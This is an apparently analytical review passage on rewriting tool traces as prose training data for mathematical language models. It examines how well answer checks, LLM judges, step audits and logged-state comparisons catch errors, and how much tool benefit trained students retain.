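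The trace also doesn't record why anyone chose the program. For example, the run on 252 and 198 doesn't explain why repeated division is a good way to find a common divisor. In the training examples of Jung and colleagues, the student receives the question, the program and the input, and has to predict the output by tracing the code. This gives it practice in carrying out a method but not in finding one, which it has to do when it is later given an ordinary mathematics problem without a program.

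Zhang and colleagues come closer to that situation. They remove the code from the student's view and turn each programming task into a story, so the prose itself has to introduce the method. In their printed example, an archivist must join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the string that comes first in alphabetical order. Sorting the fragments alphabetically doesn't work, because it puts q before qk and gives a string beginning fqqk, which comes after one beginning fqkq. The solution gives the correct rule, to put x before y if xy comes before yx, but no argument that it always works.

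It then compares f with qk, qk with q, q with zb, and zb with z, and arrives at fqkqzbz. All four comparisons are correct, but none is in the printed record, which contains only the original list, the sorted list and the answer. They are the comparisons between neighbours in the sorted list. These four are enough to confirm an order the writing model already has, but a student sorting five new fragments may need seven.

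## Checking that the rewrite matches the computation

A reader could not have detected an error in any of those four comparisons from the printed record. The same is true of every step that a language model adds to a rewrite, so the groups that produce this text test it, though some tests examine much more of it than others.

### The final answer

The easiest test compares a solution's last line with the known answer. Huang and colleagues apply it to their tool traces before any rewriting, which removes more than half of them. The test catches every mistake that changes the answer. In the circle problem, a Solver that missed the two cases where the large circle encloses only one small circle would count four circles instead of six, and its trace would be removed.

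Checking only the final answer misses mistakes that leave it unchanged. For example, a solution might put the first two centres at (−1, √15) and (−1, −√15) instead of (1, √15) and (1, −√15). Both positions are wrong, but the solution still counts two centres, so the total is still six. A small whole number is especially easy to reach by faulty reasoning.

The test can also reject good solutions. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed hard problems because it left out the box that the automatic marker looks for, even though its answer was right. These errors waste data but do not put false steps into the training text.

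### The output of each tool call

The Judge repeats the comparison for each call. Its prompt includes only the two results, not the derivation or the name of the tool. This is still enough to catch the misplaced centres, because (−1, √15) is not one of SymPy's solutions.

A derivation with two mistakes can pass, however. Here is one for the same call:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x^2 - (x-2)^2 &= 0 \\
x^2 - (x^2 - 4x - 4) &= 0 \qquad \text{(wrong: the last term of the square is } +4\text{)} \\
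4x + 4 &= 0 \\
4x &= 4 \qquad \text{(wrong: this should be } -4\text{)} \\
x &= 1, \qquad \text{so } y = \pm\sqrt{15}
\end{aligned}
$$

Either mistake alone would give x = −1, and the Judge would reject the result. Together the mistakes cancel, and the answer matches SymPy's. The solution passes both tests, but a student trained on it would learn two false rules of algebra.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many accepted derivations are faulty, but the share is probably higher for hard calls. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of reaching the right result by a faulty route. If the Translator also has a 90% chance of writing a sound derivation, about 1 in 90 accepted derivations will be faulty. If that chance is only 10%, 1 in 11 will be. Letting the Translator try again gets more of the hard calls accepted, but it doesn't reduce the share of accepted derivations that are faulty.

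The Judge accepted all or nearly all of the translations for polynomial degree, factoring and definite integrals, but a smaller share for tools that solve equations and inequalities, including those for linear systems and single-variable inequalities. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each tool's reasoning is to put into words.

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look, because an output can pass the check even when the Translator's work is wrong or missing. The polynomial (x² − 4)(x + 1)³ has degree 5, and a Translator could get most of the coefficients in its expansion wrong and still answer 5. In factoring, the correct answer is always equivalent to the original expression, so a Judge that followed its instructions literally would accept x⁴ − 1 even if the Translator returned it unchanged. The value of a definite integral, such as 14/3, is much harder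 to reach by luck, so a near-perfect rate on definite integrals is stronger evidence.

The low rate for linear systems is surprising, since elimination is routine and a model that can integrate should be able to do it. Some of the rejections may be the Judge's mistakes. For the single equation x + y = 3, SymPy returns (3 − y, y), whereas a person might write x = t and y = 3 − t. These describe the same solutions, but the Judge could treat them as different. Huang and colleagues do not separate faulty derivations from mistaken rejections.

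### When every attempt fails

When a call stays in the trace untranslated, the Rephraser still has to hide it. Suppose the call was for this system:

$$
2x + 3y - z = 5, \qquad x - y + 2z = 5, \qquad 3x + y + z = 8
$$

The Rephraser can write "Solving this system gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3." That sentence is true, but it contains no derivation, so the student has to learn to produce three numbers directly from three equations. The Rephraser could instead write out the elimination, but the same model has just failed several times to get an elimination accepted.

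Unexplained results are concentrated in equation solving and inequalities, because the tools for these have the lowest acceptance rates and so leave the most calls untranslated. A student without SymPy particularly needs to see the working in these areas.

Discarding every trace with a failed call would avoid the problem, but it would remove long solutions much more often than short ones. At the 90% acceptance rate assumed earlier, 66% of traces with four calls would survive, compared with 21% of those with fifteen. Huang and colleagues keep these traces instead, so at the same rate 79% of fifteen-call traces would contain at least one call whose translation never passed. They do not say how many of their 11,600 solutions do. A compromise would be to keep these traces but leave the unexplained results out of the loss, as Gou and colleagues did with tool outputs in ToRA.

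The paper describes no check after the Rephraser. The Rephraser shortens and merges the translations, so it could miscopy a root or drop a case even when the translations passed their check. Comparing the finished solution with the known answer again would take very little compute, but it would catch only mistakes that change the answer.

*TRUE* (2026) proposes a test that might expose the missing derivations. It reduces a solution to a list of operations, without the intermediate numbers or the final answer, and a verifier must reach the correct answer from this list alone. A language model interprets each step, and ordinary software does the calculating. If that software can only do arithmetic, it should fail on an instruction to "solve the system". But because the written results are removed, the test would miss calculation errors in the solution. If the solution expanded (x − 2)² incorrectly,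 the verifier would still expand it correctly and reach the right answer.

### Agreement with logged states

A log of the computation's intermediate states makes it possible to check the steps inside a call. If a program had subtracted one circle equation from the other and logged the result, the log would contain 4x − 4, and the derivation with 4x + 4 would fail the check. SymPy does not produce such a log, but Chen and colleagues have logs for the algorithms in their collection.

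They require the writing model to report the program's states in a fixed format as well as explaining them in prose. For Euclid's algorithm on 252 and 198, the report would look like this:

(252, 198) → (198, 54) → (54, 36) → (36, 18) → (18, 0)

A rewrite with two errors would match the log only if the errors cancelled before the next recorded state, which is far less likely than their cancelling somewhere in a whole solution.

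Anything outside the recorded states can still be wrong, such as the quotients in Euclid's algorithm or the reasons for each step. A text could falsely claim that every divisor of 252 also divides 54 (4 divides 252 but not 54) and still match the log. The comparison also covers only the reported sequence, so the explanation can be muddled even when the report matches perfectly. Chen and colleagues later converted the reports into ordinary language because models trained on the fixed format produced malformed answers on some tests. They describe no further check of the converted text.

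A state comparison also rejects valid solutions that use a different method from the program's. For example, a solution that uses the short formula for the puzzle of 17 people in a circle would fail when compared with the log of a program that deletes people from a list. Because the comparison measures fidelity to the program, it discards some text that would have been good training data for a student model that only needs valid steps.

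For the mathematics problems in the collection, Chen and colleagues compare only the final result, so the material closest to the SymPy rewrites gets the weaker check.

### Step-by-step audits by another model

An audit of the whole text can in principle catch false reasons and errors that cancel out. Jung and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 look for mistakes in 200 randomly selected solutions. They compared their own text with text in the style of CodeI/O, an earlier method in which the teacher follows the code without an execution trace. Qwen3-32B wrote both kinds of text and judged whether each solution reached the correct output.

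| | Correct final output | No error found in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the trace | 98.3% | 91.5% |
| Written from the code alone | 87.3% | 73.0% |

With 200 solutions, the margin of error on the audit figures is about 4 points for the trace-based text and 6 for the other text, so the 18.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The trace seems to have made the steps much more accurate.

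The table also gives an idea of how much an output check misses. Of the solutions written from code alone, 87.3% had the right output but only 73.0% had clean steps, so at least 14.3% reached the right output through faulty steps, or about one in six of those an output check would pass. For the trace-based text, the share is at least one in fourteen. These are rough estimates, because Jung and colleagues may have measured the two columns on different samples.

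Jung and colleagues used the audit to measure quality, not to remove bad examples. If the 8.5% error rate holds for all their roughly 15,000 examples, about 1,300 contain a faulty step.

#### How reliable is the auditor?

These figures depend on how well o3 finds errors, and Jung and colleagues describe no human check of its verdicts. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models find errors in much harder material. They had leading models solve recent olympiad problems, and mathematical experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in the solutions. The experts marked 780 steps as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. Twenty-nine models then graded the same solutions.

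For each model, Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of correct steps it accepts, *a*, and the share of wrong steps it catches, *c*. The two rates can be recovered from these figures. For o3:

$$
\frac{a + c}{2} = 0.787, \qquad \frac{2ac}{a + c} = 0.753, \qquad \text{so } a \approx 0.95 \text{ and } c \approx 0.62
$$

The equations alone do not show which rate is the larger, but Pandit and colleagues found that weak auditors fail by accepting nearly everything. The same calculation for three other models gives:

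| Auditor | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

o3 missed 38% of the wrong steps. If it also missed 38% of the flawed solutions in the audit by Jung and colleagues, and raised no false alarms, the true error rates would be about 14% with the trace and 43% without it, instead of 8.5% and 27%. The true rates are probably closer to the reported ones, since following a short program is much easier than checking an olympiad proof. The trace-based text would still have the lower error rate unless o3 missed far more errors there than in the other text.

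Jung and colleagues also do not say whether o3 received the program or the trace when it checked the solutions. Without the trace, o3 could judge only whether the steps were correct, not whether they matched the computation.

GPT-4.1's result is relevant to the SymPy rewrites because its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, carries out every step of that process. If Huang and colleagues had used it to audit full derivations, it would probably have approved almost all of them. They used it for the narrower check of comparing two final answers, which is much easier and was a reasonable choice for the model they had.

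Auditors also tend to accept claims that lack support. In one olympiad solution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. The human graders marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it. When a translation fails, the Rephraser may write a system of equations followed immediately by its solution, and an auditor with this weakness could easily accept that too.

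Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high during audits increased its harmonic mean from 61% to 75%. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick audits by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not meaningfully improve results. Somewhat encouragingly, when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 audited their own solutions, they generally judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

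These auditors all date from 2025, and newer models may well do better, but people still have to establish how good they are. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which examines where smaller models fall short as judges of proofs, notes that human labels are hard to avoid because proofs in ordinary language can't be checked automatically.

#### Leaving less to the auditor

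Much of a worked solution is calculation, which software can check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts a written solution into a form that a program can test. Each step lists the earlier steps it depends on, and calculations become expressions that the program can run. A language model checks only the inferences that software cannot test.

This kind of check would catch the cancelling errors. Setting x = 0 gives 4 for (x − 2)² but −4 for x² − 4x − 4, so the expansion is wrong even if the final answer is right. A check on dependencies might also flag a result that no earlier step supports. Converting the solution for the program could still introduce or hide errors, since the program can test only the version it receives. For algebra, where most steps are equations, this looks better than asking a model to audit everything, but Huang and colleagues and Jung and colleagues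 describe no such check on their rewrites.

Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that exact records are more useful than a model's judgement. They trained students by reinforcement learning, which makes a student's higher-scoring attempts at problems more likely. Their method scored each solution by the fraction of the program's recorded checkpoints it got right. They compared this with scoring only the final answer and with using scores from two existing auditing models.

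| How training scored the solutions | Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 66.7% |
| Final answer only | 69.4% |
| Recorded checkpoints | 70.5% |
| Auditing model PRM800K | 67.4% |
| Auditing model Math-Shepherd | 65.3% |

The checkpoints did only slightly better than the final answer alone, and both auditing models did worse than either. Zhang and colleagues think the auditors were overfitted to the mathematical derivations they were trained on and could not reliably score a different kind of solution. The experiment measures how useful each score was for training, which depends on more than how many errors it caught.

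### Which problems survive the checks

Requiring a correct solution can shift the data heavily towards easy problems. Suppose the Solver gets 80% of the easier half of the problems right and 12% of the harder half. It would solve 46% overall, the rate Huang and colleagues report, but only 13% of the surviving traces would come from the harder half. They acknowledge that their filter is "intentionally strict" and can limit the variety of the data and pass on the Solver's biases.

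One of the two ways Chen and colleagues reduce this effect is to attempt each problem five times. A problem that the model solves 12% of the time then has a 47% chance of being solved at least once. In the example above, this would raise the hard half's share of the solved problems from 13% to 32%. But a hard problem also gets five chances to pass because of a lucky error.

They also discard mathematics problems as too easy if the small model LLaMA3-8B solves them in all three attempts. A problem that this model solves 90% of the time has a 73% chance of removal, compared with 12.5% for one that it solves half the time. Their limit of 8,000 tokens works in the other direction and, they concede, may remove complex but informative solutions.

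Even careful selection may skew the training data. Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to 4.3 million texts by sampling more solutions and selecting among them. Student models trained on the larger collection kept improving in mathematics, but their scores in code, logic and algorithms levelled off or fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the selection biased the mix of examples.

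## How accurate the trained model is without the tool

A model can learn nothing from a rewritten solution even if the solution passes every check. To measure what the model learned, researchers test it on new problems without the tool and compare its accuracy with its accuracy before training. The comparison is more informative if it also includes a score with the tool.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 60% with a tool, and training on rewrites raises its score without the tool to 50%. The student has kept half of the tool's benefit. The general formula for this retained share is

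$$
R = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{base}}}
$$

A_base is the model's accuracy without the tool before training, A_student is its accuracy without the tool after training, and A_tool is the accuracy with the tool. A share of 1 means the student does as well without the tool as with it. If the tool helps, a negative share means training made the model less accurate without the tool.

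Of the groups that train on rewrites, Zhou and colleagues, who work on images, and Maimon and colleagues, who work on programs, report all three numbers. Huang and colleagues measured how much SymPy helped GPT-4o-mini, but they never tested their student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with SymPy. Jung and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues give no score with a tool for the mathematics tests. So nobody can yet calculate the retained share for mathematics, and the evidence shows only whether students improved.

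### The student trained on SymPy rewrites

Huang and colleagues tested their student on five sets of problems. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, Olympiad Bench is a collection of olympiad-level problems, MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Test | Problems | Before training | After training | Change in correct answers | Change in points | Standard error in points |
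|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 (inferred) | 7.8% | 10.0% | +2 | +2.2 | 4.2 |
| AMC | 82 (inferred) | 51.2% | 52.4% | +1 | +1.2 | 7.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 675 | 41.2% | 43.1% | +13 | +1.9 | 2.7 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 82.4% | 78.2% | −21 | −4.2 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95.5% | 91.1% | about −58 | −4.4 | 1.0 |

The paper reports only percentages, so the numbers of problems in the table are inferred. The usual test sets for the last three tests have 675, 500 and 1,319 problems, and the percentages fit those sizes. The AIME and AMC percentages do not fit a single run on the sets that the paper cites. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a model can score 6.7% or 10.0% but not 7.8%. The AMC set has 40, which allows 50.0% and 52.5% but neither of the reported scores. The table assumes the smallest sizes that fit the reported scores, which are 90 problems for AIME and 82 for AMC. The 90 AIME problems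 could be three years of tests or three runs on one year's test, and the standard error would be larger in the second case.

The standard error indicates how much a difference between two scores could vary by chance. For scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* problems, it is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}
$$

A difference smaller than about two standard errors is weak evidence of a real change, and each of the three gains is smaller than one standard error. The gains total 16 extra correct answers, with a standard error of about 20. The two losses total 79 correct answers, with a standard error of about 18, and the loss on GSM8K alone is about 4.5 times its standard error. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because both versions of the model answered the same problems, but calculating them would require the individual answers.

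Judging by the scores, the student got worse at easy word problems, probably got worse at MATH, and may or may not have improved at competition problems. Huang and colleagues give nearly the opposite reading, describing the three increases as clear gains and the two decreases as slight. SymPy helped GPT-4o-mini on MATH, and the training collection included MATH problems. If SymPy would have helped the student there too, the share of that benefit the student retained without the tool is negative on MATH500.

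Even a well-established change would be hard to attribute to SymPy, because the experiment lacks a control. The researchers could have had GPT-4.1-mini solve the same 25,000 problems in ordinary prose, then trained a second copy of the student on its correct solutions. Without that comparison, any gain could come from imitating GPT-4.1-mini rather than from the tool. The losses could also come from fine-tuning itself, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and training on another model's solutions may have disrupted methods that worked well.

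### The frog problem

Huang and colleagues explain the losses as over-reasoning: the student writes long, formal solutions where a short one would do. Their example is a GSM8K problem. A pink frog weighs 50 pounds, the same as a blue beetle and a green toad. It weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. A container holding one of each weighs 20 pounds itself. The total is

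$$
50 + 50 + 50 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 260
$$

The model solved this problem correctly before training, but afterward it wrongly answered 270. It listed the given facts, defined a variable for each animal, then wrote and solved the equations. Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the unnecessary variables, although they call the derivation logically sound.

The student made the mistake when listing the facts, before defining any variables. The list says the yellow snake weighs 20 pounds more than the red bird, but the problem compares the bird with the frog. This makes the bird 60 − 20 = 40 pounds instead of 30, so the answer is 270 instead of 260, even though every later step is correct.

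The habit of restating each fact may have made the slip more likely, since the student described each animal relative to the one before it. But the student also turned the blue beetle into a "blue disgosition", which is not a word, so training may simply have damaged the model. One example can't settle this, but anyone with the student's wrong answers could count how many begin with a miscopied fact.

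Huang and colleagues' example of success also involves a small error. The problem asks for the area inside the square |x| + |y| ≤ √512 and outside a circle of radius 16. The untrained model simplified √512 to 16 and got 256 − 256π, a negative area. The student model correctly simplified it to 16√2 and got the right answer, 1024 − 256π. Huang and colleagues credit the precise calculation to what the student learned from tools, but simplifying √512 is school arithmetic, and a student trained on any careful prose might have done the same.

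### Students trained on program runs

Jung and colleagues included the kind of control that the SymPy experiment lacks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on different texts made from the same collection of programs. In the CodeI/O version, the same teacher wrote the solutions, but without seeing a trace.

| Training text | MATH500 | LiveBench mathematics | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
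| None | 86.4 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Program code | 82.4 | 33.1 | 47.2 |
| Raw traces | 84.8 | 3.1 | 36.4 |
| Prose written without traces (CodeI/O) | 86.6 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| Prose written from traces | 86.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

Training on prose from traces gives the best average score, but its MATH500 score is the same as the untrained model's, and CodeI/O does slightly better on both mathematics tests. Its advantage over CodeI/O comes from code, logical reasoning and science questions. o3's audit had found far fewer errors in the trace-based solutions, so it is surprising that the more accurate text did not lead to better mathematics, at least for this student model.

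Some of the improvement over the untrained model may also come from shorter answers, because a model that stops repeating itself can finish more problems without reasoning any better. On LiveBench, a collection of recent test questions, the untrained model hit the length limit 123 times, and the student trained on trace-based prose hit it 72 times. The student's answers were about 20% shorter on average.

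Chen and colleagues used far more text, about 19 billion tokens, and found much larger gains, but mainly in weaker models. Llama 3 8B's average across nine mathematics tests rose from 54.8% to 63.4%, and its score on MATH rose from 16.5% to 31.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose only from 77.6% to 78.8%, and that gain depended on a set of SAT questions, where its score rose from 80.0% to 93.8%. Without the SAT questions, its average fell from 77.3% to 77.0%. Its score on MATH fell from 50.9% to 44.8%.

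The drop on MATH may have been a temporary effect of the unusual text. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on execution text and then gave it ordinary instruction training. It scored 51.5% on MATH, against 49.6% for a model that had only the instruction training. But the comparison model had much less training in total, so these results do not show that execution text is better than the same amount of other mathematics text.

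Zhang and colleagues compared training on their story problems and solutions with training on ordinary mathematics data. Fine-tuning on the stories raised Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics tests from 64.2% to 65.0%, and fine-tuning on the ordinary data raised it to 64.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B averaged 63.0% with the stories and 57.8% with the ordinary data, but this gap comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 26.7% and 3.3%. On each of the other three tests, the ordinary data did about one point better. With reinforcement learning, the two kinds of data gave results within a point of each other for all three models the researchers trained.

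Zhang and colleagues also report that ExecGrounded, which appears to be the method of Jung and colleagues, lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics average from 64.2% to 58.0%. Most of the loss was on easy word problems. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 77.6% on GSM8K, but only from 78.3% to 74.4% on MATH. The SymPy student also lost accuracy on GSM8K, so this could be a general effect of training capable models on long, mechanical solutions. However, some rows in the comparison may be mislabeled, because the scores for two other rival methods are identical to scores that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for training on contest problems.

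### How much of real execution a model can replace

Maimon and colleagues have better evidence that models can learn to trace programs from prose accounts of program runs. They fine-tuned two small models with and without these accounts and asked them what short Python functions would return. The accounts raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 37.5% to 68.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.5% to 75.5%.

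The advantage persisted after both versions practised predicting outputs through reinforcement learning. On one set of harder contest programs, the smaller model then scored 66.4% with the prose accounts and 57.1% without them. The larger model scored 79.7% and 75.7%. Practice alone can improve a model a lot, but the accounts still helped, especially for the smaller model.

The researchers then used this skill in place of a Python interpreter. A model based on CWM writes a program for a contest problem, predicts in words what the program will print for the example inputs, and compares its predictions with the correct outputs. If they differ, it can revise the program. In another version, the model gets the outputs from actually running the program.

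| Contest problems | No feedback on runs | Predicted runs | Real runs | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (DMC) | 60.8% | 63.2% | 65.3% | 53% |
| Second set (LCB-IO) | 61.0% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 46% |

By this calculation, predicting the runs provides about half the benefit of carrying them out. But the scores with no feedback come from a separate model trained only to solve problems, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of different training. The model that predicts runs can also be compared with its own first drafts. Those drafts solved 57.8% of the problems in the first set, and its final programs solved 63.2%. If its first drafts were equally good when it had real runs, predicting runs keeps 5.4 of the 7.5 points gained from real ones, or 72%.

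When Maimon and colleagues applied the procedure to models without the training, it lowered accuracy on the first set by 4.8 points for the original CWM and 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B. These models often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. Even the trained models have trouble when a program multiplies large numbers or takes logarithms, which are operations for which a mathematics student would want a tool.

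### A controlled comparison with image tools

Zhou and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment, although it concerns pictures. Their model can call four tools. One finds objects, one outlines them, one estimates the distance to any point in the picture, and one determines which way an object faces or how the camera moved between two pictures. For example, to find the farthest of three teddy bears, the model can use the tools to outline the bears and estimate the distance to each, then compare the results.

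Training has three stages. The main student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, first imitates about 2,000 successful tool traces from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It then practises using the tools through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks. In the last stage, the researchers collect about 42,000 of the student's successful traces and have the larger model rewrite them as prose.

The larger model rewrites the tool trace in two steps. After each tool call, it writes down everything the tool returned and how that changes what is known so far, without seeing the correct answer. It then receives the answer and merges these notes into one short explanation. For the teddy bears, it might give the position and estimated distance of each bear and conclude that the one at the back is farthest. The student trains on both the explanation and the original tool trace, so that it learns to work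 without tools and does not forget how to use them.

Zhou and colleagues varied the last stage and tested each version on 516 questions with six possible answers each.

| Training text in the last stage | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.3% | 66.5% |
| Answers only | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Reasoning not based on tools, with answers | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| Tool traces only | 42.2% | 89.0% |
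| Prose only | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| Tool traces and prose written in one pass | 64.5% | 90.2% |
| Tool traces and prose written in two steps | 72.7% | 91.3% |

The full method retains 67% of the benefit of the tools, calculated as (72.7 − 35.3)/(91.3 − 35.3), where 91.3% is the trained model's score with tools. Using the untrained model's score with tools, 66.5%, would give 120%, because training also taught the model to use the tools much better. The 67% figure is fairer because it compares the trained model's accuracy without tools to its own accuracy with them.

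Even 67% overstates the prose's effect. Training on the answers alone raised the score to 52.7%, so nearly half of the student's gain could come from practice with this kind of question. Measured from 52.7%, the share is (72.7 − 52.7)/(91.3 − 52.7), or 52%. The remaining 20 points are good evidence that the prose taught the student something the answers did not.

The larger model that wrote the prose also saw the pictures, so it could have added observations of its own. These are unlikely to explain much of the student's score, because the larger model scores only 40.9% on these questions without tools, far below the student it helped to train. The mathematics studies have no comparable evidence. Huang and colleagues, for example, do not report GPT-4.1-mini's scores on their five tests without SymPy.

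The questions do favour the student in one way. To write them, Zhou and colleagues used the outputs of the same kinds of tools that supplied the training text. Two people answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed, which should have removed most of the tools' mistakes. Tests from other groups are still a useful check:

| Test | Before training, no tools | After, no tools | After, with tools | Retained share | Training included its question type |
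|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 29.3 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 80% | Yes |
| BOPASK, paths | 25.8 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 98% | Yes |
| BOPASK, rearranging objects | 13.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 111% | Yes |
| DA-2K, relative distance | 68.1 | 80.8 | 91.8 | 54% | No |
| MMSI, camera motion | 27.0 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 66% | No |
| MMSI, camera positions | 25.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 23% | No |

The student model kept at least 80% of the benefit on tests that have a matching training set, and 23% to 66% on the others. Unusually, on rearranging objects it did better without the tools than with them. The drop on unfamiliar tests suggests that the student partly learned how to answer particular kinds of question. A model trained on mathematics could show the same pattern, doing well on problems like those in its training text and losing much of the benefit on others.

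Zhou and colleagues' two larger students scored higher without tools on the main test than the smaller one, at 76.3% and 75.0%, but they also started from higher scores. Their retained shares were 66% and 64%, about the same as the smaller model's. Zhou and colleagues argue that larger models absorb more from the tools, but the retained shares don't show this.

### The same solutions in different words

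The form of the training text also made a large difference in the experiment with image tools. The student trained only on tool traces scored 42.2% without tools, and the one trained only on prose scored 71.1%, even though both kinds of text came from the same successful solutions. The main reason is probably that the training loss leaves out the tools' outputs in a tool trace, as in ToRA, but includes them in the prose.

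The student scored 64.5% when the larger model rewrote each trace in one pass and 72.7% when it used two steps, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewriting a whole trace at once can obscure how later observations depend on earlier ones. The student's answers were also longer after one-pass rewriting, averaging 451 tokens instead of 274.

Jung and colleagues found an even larger difference, with an average of 36.4 for training on raw traces and 58.5 for prose. Some of this difference may reflect the format of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning. The student trained on raw traces scored 3.1 on LiveBench mathematics but 84.8 on MATH500, so it could still solve mathematics problems. It may have answered many LiveBench questions in a format that the automatic marker could not read.

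The wording of the training questions also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared their stories with the original contest problems, using the same test inputs. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.0% in mathematics after fine-tuning on the stories, but only 43.4% after fine-tuning on the contest versions, about 21 points below its score before fine-tuning.

They think contest problems prompt a model to recall programs it has seen before. To test this, they gave an untrained Qwen3 model the same tasks in different forms, including contest problems and stories. The model tried to write code for 38.7% of the contest versions but only 0.7% of the stories, and its accuracy was 23.8% on the contest versions and 42.2% on the stories. Recalled code can't explain the whole gap, because among the attempts that contained no code, accuracy was still only 27.2% on the contest versions, compared with 42.4% on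 the stories. The stories may have been easier to understand.

All of these comparisons change more than the wording, because a rewriting model also adds explanations, leaves out details and sometimes makes mistakes. Still, the differences in results are large enough to complicate any claim that a student model has learned from a tool. The solutions written by Huang and colleagues differ from ordinary ones in layout and level of detail as well as in their checked algebra, and any of these could have affected the student. Training on deliberately wrong steps in the same style would test more directly whether the correctness of the algebra matters.

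### Why algebra may carry over less well

The image student kept about two-thirds of the tools' benefit on the main test, while the SymPy student showed no clear gain. One reason may be that the image student had much more room to improve. It started at 35.3% on questions where guessing would give about 17%, whereas the SymPy student already solved 95.5% of GSM8K and 82.4% of MATH500. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their weaker models gained the most.

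Zhou and colleagues also trained on more data, using about 42,000 rewritten solutions to adjust all of their student's parameters, whereas Huang and colleagues used 11,600 to adjust about 1% of their student's parameters. A larger SymPy experiment on a weaker student might therefore give a better result.

In one respect, algebra should be easier to absorb. *Tool-to-Self* distinguishes two ways an image tool can help. Sometimes the model has the information it needs and lacks only the computation, as when it misreads a readable chart. Other times the tool works on a sharper picture than the model receives, so it supplies details the model never had. To separate the two, the researchers reran the tools on the pictures as the model receives them and checked whether the tools still helped.

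The researchers then looked for questions that a model trained with tools could answer without them, but that a model trained without tools still got wrong. The share of such questions peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14% where only the computation was missing, but stayed near 2%, no more than noise, where the information was missing. When the researchers gave the model sharper pictures, the questions with missing information became almost as learnable as those missing only the computation. Training the model explicitly to predict what the tools would return raised the share to 42% for questions missing only the computation.

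An equation contains all the information SymPy uses to solve it. If missing information were the only obstacle, a student model could learn to do without SymPy completely.

Algebra requires more precision than most questions about pictures. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely their student could reproduce the tools' outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. During the last stage of training, the average rose only from 45.6 to 61.6, yet accuracy without tools rose from 40.1% to 74.0%, so rough estimates were evidently good enough for many of the questions. A student that places three teddy bears at 1.1, 1.8 and 2.9 metres will pick the right one even if every distance is off by 10%, whereas an answer of 1.1 to 4x − 4 = 0 is also off by 10% but is wrong.

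## Which parts of the tool's work are hard to do in words

A tool supplies more than exact values. One problem in Lin and Xu's paper concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists.

Their model starts in words. It sets x = a/(a + b) and works out that a pair counts if this equation has a solution between 0 and 1, other than x = 1/2:

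$$
m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi
$$

The equation has no simple formula for x, so the model looks for places where the difference between the two sides changes sign. It writes a short Python program that calculates this difference at a few values of x for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program finds 940.

The model chose the method, while the interpreter did the calculations and went through all the cases. A student without the tool has to do all of this in words.

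### Choosing a method

A method is usually short and applies to many problems. For example, subtracting one circle's equation from another takes one line of text and works for any radii. The same step appears in many training solutions with different numbers, so a student model can learn when to use it. But the model has to calculate the numbers afresh for each problem.

A Python interpreter can't correct a bad method. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used Burnside's lemma, a rule that counts patterns by averaging over their symmetries. The model's written work gave 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then called Python once, with the same faulty assumptions in the program, and integer division dropped the .625. The model answered 75,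 but the correct answer is 88.

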